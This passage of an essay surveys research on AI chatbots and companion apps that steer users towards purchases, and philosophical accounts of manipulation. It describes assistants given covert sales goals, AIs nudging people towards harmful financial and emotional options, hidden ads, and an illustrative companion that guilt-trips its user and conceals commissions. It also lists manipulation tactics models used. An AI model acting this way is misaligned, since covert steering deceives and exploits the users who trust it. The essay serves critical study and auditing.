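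But about two-thirds of participants took the money, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Most evidently cared little about the book they had chosen, and such a choice is probably easy to change. The catalogue also came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, so a person steered towards a random title didn't lose much. A real sponsor might pay for promotion because its product is overpriced or hard to sell.

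The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasive versions, 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and an insignificant 1.2 points with the search engine. If 35% had kept their book at first, a 5-point fall means one in seven of them changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they may not have connected the word "Sponsored" with how the chatbot was talking to them. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, although that doesn't settle whether the steering was manipulative.

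### Assistants with a hidden goal

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a simpler version of this test. In it, 528 people in Britain spent ten minutes discussing two Haruki Murakami novels with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then said which one they would buy. The researchers instructed the assistant to steer some people towards *Norwegian Wood* and others towards *Kafka on the Shore* without lying.

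Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The experiment had no neutral assistant, so this figure compares steering one way with steering the other way. If the steering was equally strong in both directions, each direction changed the choice of about 18% of participants compared with no steering.

Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said, when asked, that the assistant had tried to influence them. That is far more than in the Princeton bookshop, but these participants had only two books to compare, had been told that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, and could earn a bonus for answering correctly. Steering still had a significant effect on those who noticed it.

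In both bookshops, the worst outcome was a slightly less suitable novel. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI could steer people towards options that would harm them. They gave 233 participants hypothetical financial or emotional problems, such as choosing a product or dealing with a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that didn't exist and one that would make the buyer dependent on it, while the harmful responses to emotional problems included self-blame and withdrawal. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI.

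People moved to a harmful option in 61% of financial decisions after talking to an AI with a hidden goal, compared with 28% after talking to a neutral AI. In emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. (The paper's abstract gives 36% instead of 28%, without explaining the difference.) The hidden goal added about 33 points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones, so its effect was similar in both. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions, but people also moved to harmful options more often in financial decisions when the AI was neutral.

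A third version of the AI had both a hidden goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, but it led people to harmful options no more often than the version with only the hidden goal. A company therefore wouldn't need a neuromarketing expert to write the instructions, at least for decisions like these. In the emotional problems, the AI with the tactics mostly tried to make people feel good and used guilt in only about 5% of its replies. Fewer than 10% of its users mentioned signs of a hidden motive in these problems, compared with 29% in the financial ones. That may matter for companions, because many of the problems people bring to them are emotional. But the participants faced no consequences from their decisions, and the researchers had excluded people whose health conditions might make them vulnerable to distress.

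### Ads woven into replies

A chatbot can also slip products into conversations that have nothing to do with shopping. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a system that did this in four steps:

1. A language model assigned the conversation to one of 576 topics, such as tourist destinations.
2. It inferred the user's demographics, interests and personality from their messages.
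3. Software picked one of ten products for that topic at random, as a stand-in for an auction between advertisers.
4. The chatbot received instructions to work the product subtly into its reply.

If someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the chatbot might recommend a particular calorie-tracking app. The researchers told 179 people that they were studying the chatbot's personality, and gave each person a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads.

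People rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads, perhaps because naming a real app sounds more useful than advising someone to count calories. About half of the people with labelled ads said they hadn't noticed the "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Hardly anyone clicked it, and more people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), Tang and Shin add that some participants said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot.

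When the researchers told participants about the ads, many called the practice manipulative and intrusive. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports similar opinions from a survey of 48 people, 65% of whom considered ads in AI replies unacceptable and 4% acceptable. People can evidently dislike the idea of these ads and still prefer replies that contain them. Neither study measured purchases, and Tang and colleagues had only about 60 people in each of their three groups.

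### Saying who is selling

Disclosure can have a large effect when it changes how people see the seller. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment in which a financial company's customers received sales calls from a chatbot or a human. A chatbot that didn't reveal it was an AI sold as well as the company's proficient staff. Telling customers before the conversation that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79% (cited in Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*).

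That finding probably doesn't apply much to companions, because their users generally know they are talking to an AI. Dana knows that Wren is software, but not that the company behind it earns a commission. Research by Farmer and Harding is closer to her situation. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports their finding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for a product recommended by an AI, compared with one recommended by a human.

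This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Princeton experiment, where labels barely changed people's choices. Those labels identified sponsored books without explaining that the chatbots were arguing on the sponsor's behalf, and the chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Participants also paid nothing for their book, so the experiment couldn't have detected a fall in the price they were willing to pay. A more useful warning might come from Wren, which could tell Dana just before recommending the gummies that its maker earns money if she buys them. Researchers could test that wording against a small label.

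### Why ordinary assistants rarely push a sale

Tannenbaum argues that general assistants are poor at selling, and that this is probably good for buyers. The evidence includes 56 older conversations with GPT models in which someone clearly wanted to buy something. The assistant's first reply contained a recommendation in 24 of them, but never a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In a newer set from GPT-5.4, such phrases appeared in answers to only about 10% of prompts that used words like "buy" or "order".

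Counting phrases doesn't measure sales, since a recommendation can sell a product without mentioning a cart. Tannenbaum also works for Aiso, a company that monitors how AI models answer questions about its customers' brands. In a small pilot, GPT-5 nano suggested a concrete next step in all five shopping scenarios when instructed to act as a sales representative, and in two when it acted as an ordinary assistant. It clearly chose the right product in three of the five under either set of instructions.

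These findings are compatible with the bookshop results, where the neutral chatbot also barely affected people's choices but the same models sold effectively when told to persuade. An assistant that doesn't push products may just not have been told to.

Selling is harder when a purchase is expensive and personal. Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese matchmaking service that charges parents between ¥469 and ¥1,688 to find partners for their adult children. In a pilot study, its AI sales agent tried to close the sale in 72% of conversations, but no customer reached the level of trust the researchers had defined as necessary. The pilot sample was not random, so the result can't show how often such agents fail.

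In their larger sample of 60 conversations with human sales staff, finding out what customers needed and judging when to move towards a sale were associated with purchases, but remembering what customers had said earlier was not. A companion's long memory may therefore be less valuable to a seller than its timing.

Most of these experiments involved a single session with an unfamiliar assistant, and little or nothing was at stake. A companion might sell better because people trust it and it can choose when to pitch, but it might sell worse if they discover that it earns commission. People became less attached to their book after learning that a chatbot had promoted it, and they could feel more betrayed by a supposed friend than by a shopping assistant. The one-session experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

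### What ChatGPT and Meta do now

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In August, OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That was less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users.

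According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. They appear below the reply, with a label, or while ChatGPT is generating an image. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that the chat model can't see them unless the user shares one with it, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and features.

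OpenAI uses conversations to choose which ads ChatGPT shows. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, and the system then runs an auction. If personalisation is on, it can also draw on past chats and saved memories. Users who turn personalisation off will still see ads based on the current conversation.

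ChatGPT's ads are closest to the version in the Princeton experiment where a neutral chatbot put sponsored books first. But even that chatbot included the sponsored books among its own recommendations, while OpenAI keeps ads outside the reply. If OpenAI follows its stated terms, the 61% figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT. However, an ad can also let the user message the advertiser directly, and the advertiser could answer with its own persuasive sales chatbot.

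The rules on advertising in sensitive conversations matter most for people who use ChatGPT as a companion. *Advertising in AI Chatbots* quotes a policy that excludes ads from "emotionally reliant contexts" and from conversations about mental and personal health. Its author, Snyder, who works for an advertising industry body, points out that such terms need clearer definitions. If a user told ChatGPT that she had slept four hours and couldn't face a meeting, the software would have to classify the conversation as one about health, one involving emotional reliance, or one where a mattress ad was allowed.

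Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that in April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, while keeping them out of sensitive ones. In one company's test, ads appeared on 29% of commercial healthcare prompts. These ads don't necessarily break the rule about personal health, since asking which vitamin brand to buy is different from describing an illness, but many conversations include both.

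Tang and Shin write that Meta has started to customise the ads people see on Facebook and Instagram based on their interactions with its AI tools. When Meta announced the change in October 2025, it gave the example that someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. The company said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads. Users could not opt out unless they stopped using the chatbot, though the change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. A person who sees the ad for boots days later may not know that a conversation led to it.

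Microsoft has run ads in its chatbot since 2023, and Google shows them in its AI search mode. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its Claude chatbot free of ads.

### Ads and upselling in companion apps

Companion apps also sell advertising. Character.AI's advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). The company was still losing $8 million a month and has filed for bankruptcy protection. With its other income and costs unchanged, it would need more than four times as much advertising revenue to break even. A new owner might therefore consider having characters recommend sponsors' products, although these figures are not evidence that any Character.AI character has done so.

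The sale could also give a new company the record of what users confided to characters under the previous owner's terms. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general wants any buyer to honour users' requests to opt out. The coalition points to 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had said they were under 18. The Consumer Federation of America has warned that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, including those with therapist characters, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026).

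The main product of many companion apps is the relationship itself. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that every companion app it evaluated used in-app currencies, which make it harder to see how much real money something costs. Users could spend these currencies on items for the character or on more and better AI-generated content. Nomi and Replika didn't make clear what a subscription would unlock, and Replika, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu didn't make clear how to cancel one.

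Games have used virtual coins and confusing subscriptions for years. A companion app can add an emotional reason to pay, such as a character who would love a gift or has a private photo to share. Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns when they "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to serve the product's interests over the user's. They argue that companies could make money through this kind of manipulation. A company could easily measure how much it increases spending by randomly varying whether the character or an ordinary menu offers the same paid item, but would have good commercial reasons not to publish the result.

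### The "intention economy"

In December 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge predicted an "intention economy", in which companies would compete for people's intentions as they now compete for their attention. An AI assistant would learn from conversation what someone might want to do, perhaps before the person had decided. The company behind it could sell that information or steer the person towards whoever paid. In one of their examples, an assistant remembers that a user feels overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket the two had discussed.

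This was a forecast, and by late 2026 only parts of it had come true:

| Part of the forecast | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software infers what people want from their conversations | In use for ads in ChatGPT |
| Advertisers bid for the chance to respond | In use in ChatGPT |
| Companies trade records of what individuals want | OpenAI says it never sells user data; Character.AI's chats could pass to a buyer |
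| The AI steers people towards whoever pays | Works in experiments; OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers |

The first two parts have precedents in search advertising. Search engines have auctioned ads against people's queries for more than twenty years, and a search for "cheap flights to Rome" already shows an intention to travel. A chatbot can learn about the trip earlier, along with the user's budget and the quarrel that prompted the trip, but an ad below its reply works much like an ad beside search results.

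The largest change would be for the AI itself to argue for the advertiser. Outsiders can partly check for this by asking ChatGPT the same questions many times, from accounts with and without ads, and comparing how it describes advertisers and their competitors. This would miss any bias built into the model for all users, so they would also need to compare answers from before and after a company began advertising. They should count caveats about competitors as well as praise for advertisers, because a chatbot can favour a sponsor by being more critical of its competitors.

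## How to tell persuasion from manipulation

A chatbot that criticizes only its sponsor's competitors is biased, but it takes a further argument to show that it is manipulative. Salespeople have always praised their own products, and customers mostly expect it. Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation is different from both rational persuasion, which means giving someone good reasons, and coercion, which means leaving someone no acceptable choice, for example by threatening to fire them. They disagree about what lies between the two.

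The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, lists ten tactics a person might use to change a friend's mind, such as charm, exaggeration, nagging, making the friend feel guilty or doubt their own judgement, and threatening to end the friendship. Most people would call most of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, think no definition will cover them all. Five proposals are still useful for judging an AI companion, though each has trouble with some familiar case.

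### Bypassing reason

The simplest proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A subliminal message that made people buy cola without thinking would clearly qualify, but such messages barely work, and everyday tactics rarely stop people from thinking altogether. A woman who feels guilty, for example, still thinks about what to do. Taken literally, this proposal implies that none of Irving's tactics are manipulative.

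A looser version counts any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation, and it has the opposite problem of including too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs can influence smokers who already know the risks. Someone who dresses up for a first date gives little evidence of what they are usually like. Hardly anyone would call either manipulative.

Other philosophers argue that manipulation makes reasoning go worse instead of bypassing it. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators turn people's ability to respond to reasons against them. Wren's guilt-inducing goodbye could work this way. Dana might think that friends shouldn't leave each other lonely, that Wren will be lonely without her, and that she should therefore stay. The conclusion follows, but the problem is what Wren has led her to believe. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses or impairs reasoning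 covers both the subliminal message and the goodbye, but we still need to know what counts as impairing it.

### Keeping the influence hidden

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. It gives the example of a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who put the finest martinis in front of this person are not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are doing and weigh it like any other consideration. Other friends know that the person worries about gaining weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person decides not to drink and agrees that this is the better choice, but these friends have still manipulated the person because they concealed why the articles appeared.

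The example shows that hidden influence can consist of true statements and can benefit the target. It also shows the account's main attraction. People who know that someone is trying to steer them can allow for it, but if they don't know, someone else's plan shapes what feels like their own decision.

Nobody knows everything that influences them, so the account needs a limit on what counts as hidden. Susser and colleagues suggest that an influence is hidden if it violates assumptions people can usually rely on. Smokers who see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want them to quit. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden. Dana assumes that Wren suggests things because of what she has told it, and the commission violates that assumption.

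Open guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. His methods are obvious but still seem manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept that their account excludes such cases. They would say the father coerced his daughter if she could not resist, and otherwise persuaded her with a bad reason.

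That answer is hard to accept for AI companions. A user may recognise a guilt trip, find it unpleasant and stay anyway, but "coercion" seems too strong a word for that. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who appeals to a customer's vanity stops being a manipulator as soon as the customer notices. Susser and colleagues can account for the salesman because they also describe "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation even if they sometimes fail, but they can't account for the open guilt trip in the same way.

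### Causing faulty beliefs and feelings

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observes that manipulation is among the most common wrongs people do to friends and loved ones. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, and an emotion should fit the situation. Someone manipulates another person by trying to make that person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals.

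This account explains well why some emotional appeals are legitimate. A doctor who frightens a patient about a dangerous symptom produces a fear that fits the facts, while a salesperson who frightens a customer about a harmless mole does not. Manipulation doesn't have to be secret, since people can feel excessive guilt while knowing who caused it.

The 1996 version uses the influencer's own ideals. Micha Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) calls such accounts "influencer-centered". The father in Barnhill's example sincerely believes that his daughter ought to feel guilty, so by this standard he isn't manipulating her. The standard is even harder to apply to a language model, which may have no view about what Dana should feel. Barnhill instead uses objective ideals and adds that the influence must be of a kind that typically or probably goes against the target's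 interests.

We can judge Wren's goodbye without settling whether machines are conscious, because even a human friend who was truly lonely would be wrong to make Dana feel guilty for going to bed at midnight. Still, whether Wren can really be lonely does seem to matter under an objective standard, since Dana's guilt rests on a false belief if Wren has no feelings. Companions and chatbots often suggest that they have feelings. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who sought emotional support from AI, found frequent claims of this kind in chat transcripts.

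The account explains nagging less well. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may wear down a parent who has no false beliefs or misplaced feelings and just wants quiet. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader account to cover such cases, in which manipulation works by causing mistakes. Someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their better judgement. This describes a user who knows she should sleep but keeps talking to reassure her AI companion, though critics doubt that all pressure works this way.

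### Exploiting a weakness

In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing people by deceiving them or playing on a supposed weakness. This explains how the same message can be harmless to one person and manipulative to another. For example, "Don't go yet" has less effect on a user who is bored with the app than on someone who finds it hard to disappoint people.

A companion can identify which kind of user it has. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a companion called Day that kept detailed psychological profiles of participants and used them to guide its conversations. One profile recorded deep guilt and a habit of being generous at the person's own expense, with a recommendation to gently challenge that habit. That sounds like what a good therapist would do, but a company could use the same notes to find the users most susceptible to a guilt-laden goodbye. Another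 participant, after learning that Day had conversational goals, said they had had no idea.

Susser and colleagues think manipulators can exploit people's weaknesses, and that manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets those weaknesses. Uber, for example, sent notifications to drivers who tried to log off, urging them to keep earning. Susser and colleagues don't consider these manipulative, because drivers could see what the company wanted and everyone received much the same message. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the notifications to arrive when a driver's bills were due. Wren's sleep products similarly reach Dana on the nights when she is most tired.

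Relying on a weakness isn't always exploiting it. Reminders work because people are forgetful, and nobody objects to them. Too broad a definition of weakness also causes problems. If not knowing a product's true price counts as a weakness, everyone is vulnerable to every seller, and we can no longer use the account to identify which sellers are manipulators.

### Not caring whether there is a reason

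Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. It has two parts:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator doesn't care whether that method reveals any reasons the person has to do so.

The car salesman counts as manipulating the customer even if the customer recognizes the tactic, because he would have appealed to vanity even if it told the customer nothing about the car. The father who relies on guilt also counts as manipulating. Someone can manipulate without wanting to mislead anyone and without harming the target.

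This account suits systems that learn from users' reactions. If a company trains Wren only to keep Dana talking, it chooses replies by a measure that ignores whether she has any reason to stay. Under this account, that is enough to count as manipulation, even if the company doesn't want her to feel guilty.

However, the account counts a wide range of behavior as manipulation. A nurse who holds a frightened patient's hand just to calm them, without caring whether the gesture reveals a reason to be calm, would count as a manipulator. Klenk accepts that parents of young children often do too, and suspects that much of what they do is permissible. This position is consistent, but it means that showing that a companion manipulates its users isn't enough to show that it wrongs them.

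| Account | Must it be intentional? | Must it be secret? | Must it cause harm? | An emotional appeal is legitimate when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impairing reason | In most versions | No | No | it helps the person see a real reason |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes | No | the person can tell what it is for |
| Faulty beliefs and feelings | In the 1996 version | No | No, though Barnhill looks at the person's interests | the feeling fits the facts |
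| Exploiting weakness | Usually | No | No | it doesn't take advantage of a weakness |
| Careless influence | Needs an aim, not a wish to mislead | No | No | the sender cares whether it reveals a reason |

None of the five requires actual harm, although some legal definitions do. The five differ more over intention, which matters when training produces behaviour nobody intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several options for such cases. We could say that manipulation never needs intention, that software without intentions can't manipulate, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. We could instead hold designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour.

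The last option works best for companions because it doesn't require anyone to infer a model's mental states, and it still holds a company responsible for failing to look. If managers knowingly keep a behaviour that began as a side effect of training, it is no longer an accident on any of these accounts.

### Four messages from Wren

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same messages.

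Dana asks Wren to remind her every evening to take her blood pressure tablets. This isn't manipulation on any account, because she knows why the message arrives and it reminds her of a reason she already has. If Wren starts adding that it will be heartbroken if she falls ill, the goal is still Dana's own, but the method resembles the guilt-laden goodbye. Many philosophers would say there is still a moral reason to prefer a plainer reminder, even if the emotional one gets her to take her tablets more often. The objection would be much weaker if Dana had asked Wren to nag her mercilessly.

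**A guilt-laden goodbye.** Dana says goodnight, and Wren replies that it will be all alone until morning. In experiments, replies like this kept people chatting a little longer. If Dana finds it hard to disappoint others, the message plays on a weakness. Her guilt is also out of proportion to going to bed. The message is careless influence if the company selected it because it works. The hidden-influence account gives a less certain answer, because the plea is in plain view. It applies only if the company has concealed something that matters, for instance that Wren isn't lonely or that training rewarded replies that delay users. A user who knows both facts and still feels bad about leaving is a problem for that account.

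**A disclosed product suggestion.** Wren writes that Dana mentioned sleeping badly, that the company earns a commission on some magnesium gummies, that the evidence for them is limited, and that a regular bedtime costs nothing. This is close to rational persuasion. A small "Sponsored" label would disclose much less. Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, about identifying moments when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied offering tools to target ads by emotional state. Susser and colleagues argue that targeting ads at such moments would be manipulative, because few teenagers would know why they were seeing that ad just then. They would still know it was an ad. Similarly, Wren could disclose the commission but hide that it had waited for a bad night to suggest the gummies.

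Klenk's account is stricter still. One of his examples is a woman approaching 30 who sees more and more online ads for baby products. She works in marketing and understands exactly what the advertisers are doing, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk considers the ads manipulative. If the company chose Wren's wording from ten drafts only because it would sell the most gummies, Klenk would consider it manipulative even with a disclosure.

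**An undisclosed suggestion that pleases the buyer.** Wren recommends the lavender pillow spray without mentioning the commission. Dana buys it, sleeps well and is happy with it. This case resembles that of the friends who posted articles about calories, so it is manipulation under the hidden-influence account. Dana also has a false belief if she thinks Wren had only her sleep in mind. Barnhill's version is harder to apply because the spray may have been in Dana's interests, though concealing a commission usually isn't in a buyer's interests.

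Dana's satisfaction doesn't settle the matter, because she may not know that a cheaper spray would have worked as well or that she would have slept better anyway. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, also distinguish the economic harm of online manipulation from a deeper harm to people's control over their own decisions. Dana may have suffered only the second. She might still want the spray after learning about the commission, as most people who had kept a promoted book still did in the Princeton experiment. If so, the damage is small, but she should have had that information when she decided.

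| Account | Reminder | Guilt-laden goodbye | Disclosed suggestion | Undisclosed, happy buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impairing reason | No | Probably | No | Probably |
| Hidden influence | No | Only if something important is concealed | Not if the timing is disclosed too | Yes |
| Faulty beliefs and feelings | No | Yes, by an objective standard | Not if the worry is in proportion | Yes, if she thinks the advice is disinterested |
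| Exploiting weakness | No | Yes, for some users | Possibly, on a bad night | Possibly, on a bad night |
| Careless influence | No | Yes, if chosen because it works | Depends on how the company chose it | Depends on how the company chose it |

The accounts agree on the reminder and nearly agree on the hidden commission. They differ on influence that is open but unfair, and on sales pitches that are honest but chosen only for their effect. A company that wanted to avoid the dispute could disclose its commissions and remove the guilt trips, which would address the clearest objections under each account.

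Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right, so we can tell when someone has done wrong without agreeing on a definition of manipulation. In the pillow spray case, we might say that customers have a right to know when an adviser earns money from the advice.

### The fake friend

Dana is open to Wren's suggestions partly because she trusts it. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025), a paper on advertising in AI search, introduced the term "fake friend dilemma" for the risk that a conversational agent will exploit such trust to achieve other objectives. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) extends the idea to any AI that appears supportive while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's. The harms include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

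Users get little from a companion they don't trust at all, but trusting it completely makes them easy to exploit. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws two distinctions that can help users trust more selectively. It separates trust in an assistant's competence from trust that its aims match the user's, and trust in the assistant from trust in its developer. Dana has good evidence that Wren remembers what she tells it, but that isn't evidence about whether the company puts her sleep ahead of its commission.

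People may not distinguish between these kinds of trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants exchanged messages for a week with a human and with an AI posing as one. They reported more emotional trust in the AI and a stronger connection with it, yet when asked afterwards, they were good at identifying which partner was the AI. An AI posing as a human is different from a companion that users know to be software, but the result suggests that warmth can win trust without any evidence of good intentions.

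An obvious reply is that human relationships also involve mixed motives. A friend who sells insurance may care about Dana and also want the commission. Barbers chat warmly with customers and hope for a tip. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often benign, and that romantic love may require some of both. Cohen likewise thinks a little manipulation helps people get along.

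The reply refutes the view that affection and self-interest must never mix. A commission doesn't make Wren a fake friend if the product suits Dana and Wren would have suggested it anyway. But Dana knows that her friend sells insurance and can discount the advice accordingly. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which are different for close friends than for a customer and a salesperson. Wren presents itself as Dana's friend while the company uses it to sell to her. If the company made that plain, the comparison with the insurance seller would be much fairer.

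Disclosure wouldn't remove every difference between a companion and a human friend. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companions promise intimacy but are built in a way that rules out a truly mutual relationship. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) argues that generative AI isn't a moral agent and so can't be a true friend. A human friend who gave Dana bad advice for money could feel ashamed, apologise and lose her friendship. Wren can produce an apology, but only the company can refund her or change the way it sells. These arguments give us a reason to judge the company's conduct instead of Wren's apparent sincerity, though they don't show that every friendly chatbot is manipulative.

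### Measuring the attempt and the effect

Researchers can't directly observe a faulty mental state or a careless attitude. Google DeepMind instead measures process harm and outcome harm separately. Process harm is the wrong done by undermining a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the person's beliefs or behaviour change for the worse.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, or a choice between two invented supplements for a problem such as poor sleep. They rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again. They could then act on their view, for example by giving up part of a bonus to try a supplement.

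The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three ways of learning more:

- **Cards:** a set of arguments favouring one side, with no AI.
- **Covert goal:** a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to promote one side without deceiving people or inventing information.
- **Instructed manipulation:** a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

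To measure the process, a second language model searched every AI reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people or groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

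Each conversation included at least five replies. If cues were equally likely in every reply and independent of one another, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be:

covert goal: 1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 37%

instructed manipulation: 1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ ≈ 84%

Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real shares may be lower. Still, a company that gives its model a sales target and tells it to be honest shouldn't assume the model will avoid these tactics.

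The effects on people did not follow the same pattern:

| Subject | Effect of the AI compared with the cards | Effect of adding instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | More people changed or strengthened their views and invested their bonus | Strengthened more views, with no other significant difference |
| Public policy | More people changed or strengthened their views and agreed to sign a petition | No significant difference |
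| Health | With only a covert goal, the AI strengthened fewer views than the cards did | Reversed more people's views, but didn't significantly increase spending |

In the policy studies, the instructions more than tripled the rate of cues without significantly changing the results. The health results are harder to explain. The model's safety training may have made it cautious about supplements, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

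Individual cues were no better as a guide. Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear were less likely to change people's views, while those in which it maligned others or cast doubt on people's surroundings were more likely to. The researchers didn't assign cues at random, so the result for guilt may have arisen because the model used it when someone was already resisting. They also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

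A company therefore can't substitute one kind of test for the other. If it counts only cues, it may miss a conversation that changes minds without using any. If it measures only changes of mind, it will miss a guilt trip that failed, and it may mistake good arguments for manipulation. Bad outcomes can also occur without manipulation. Dana might dislike a spray that Wren honestly recommended for good reasons.

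Both of DeepMind's measures also have gaps. A changed opinion is only a proxy for harm, since neither fund was necessarily a bad choice. Wren can also recommend the pillow spray without mentioning the commission and show none of the eight cues. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even if every stated fact is true. To detect selective disclosure, an auditor would need to know what the system left out and who was paying.

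*Open Challenges* also argues that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. Reliance is appropriate when people have good reason to rely on a system. That suggests a better test of outcomes. Researchers could have a companion recommend a product that suits only some users and check whether the others turn it down. The DeepMind researchers name companionship among the settings that still need testing.

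### Questions to ask about a message

Each account suggests a question to ask. Users can answer some of these questions themselves, but designers and auditors will usually need the company's records. One worrying answer doesn't prove manipulation, but it shows what needs fixing.

1. Would the user be surprised to learn who is paying, what the system knows about them, or why the message came now? If so, the influence is hidden. An auditor can compare what the user saw with the system's instructions and notes.
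2. Does the message depend on a false belief, or on a feeling out of proportion to the facts? This comes from Noggle's account. "I'll be lonely without you" is an easy example to spot.
3. Would it still work if the user took a night to think it over? If not, it may be getting around their reasoning. Designers can test this by adding a delay before a purchase.
4. Does the system send it more often to people who are tired, lonely or eager to please? That would suggest it is exploiting weaknesses. An auditor can run the same conversation with different user profiles.
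5. How did the company choose this message over the alternatives? If it looked only at sales or time spent, the influence is careless in Klenk's sense, even if every word is true.
6. Would the advice change if the commission went to a different product? If it would, the user has what Erickson calls a fake friend. An auditor can swap the sponsors and ask again.

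## Laws and design rules, and whether they work

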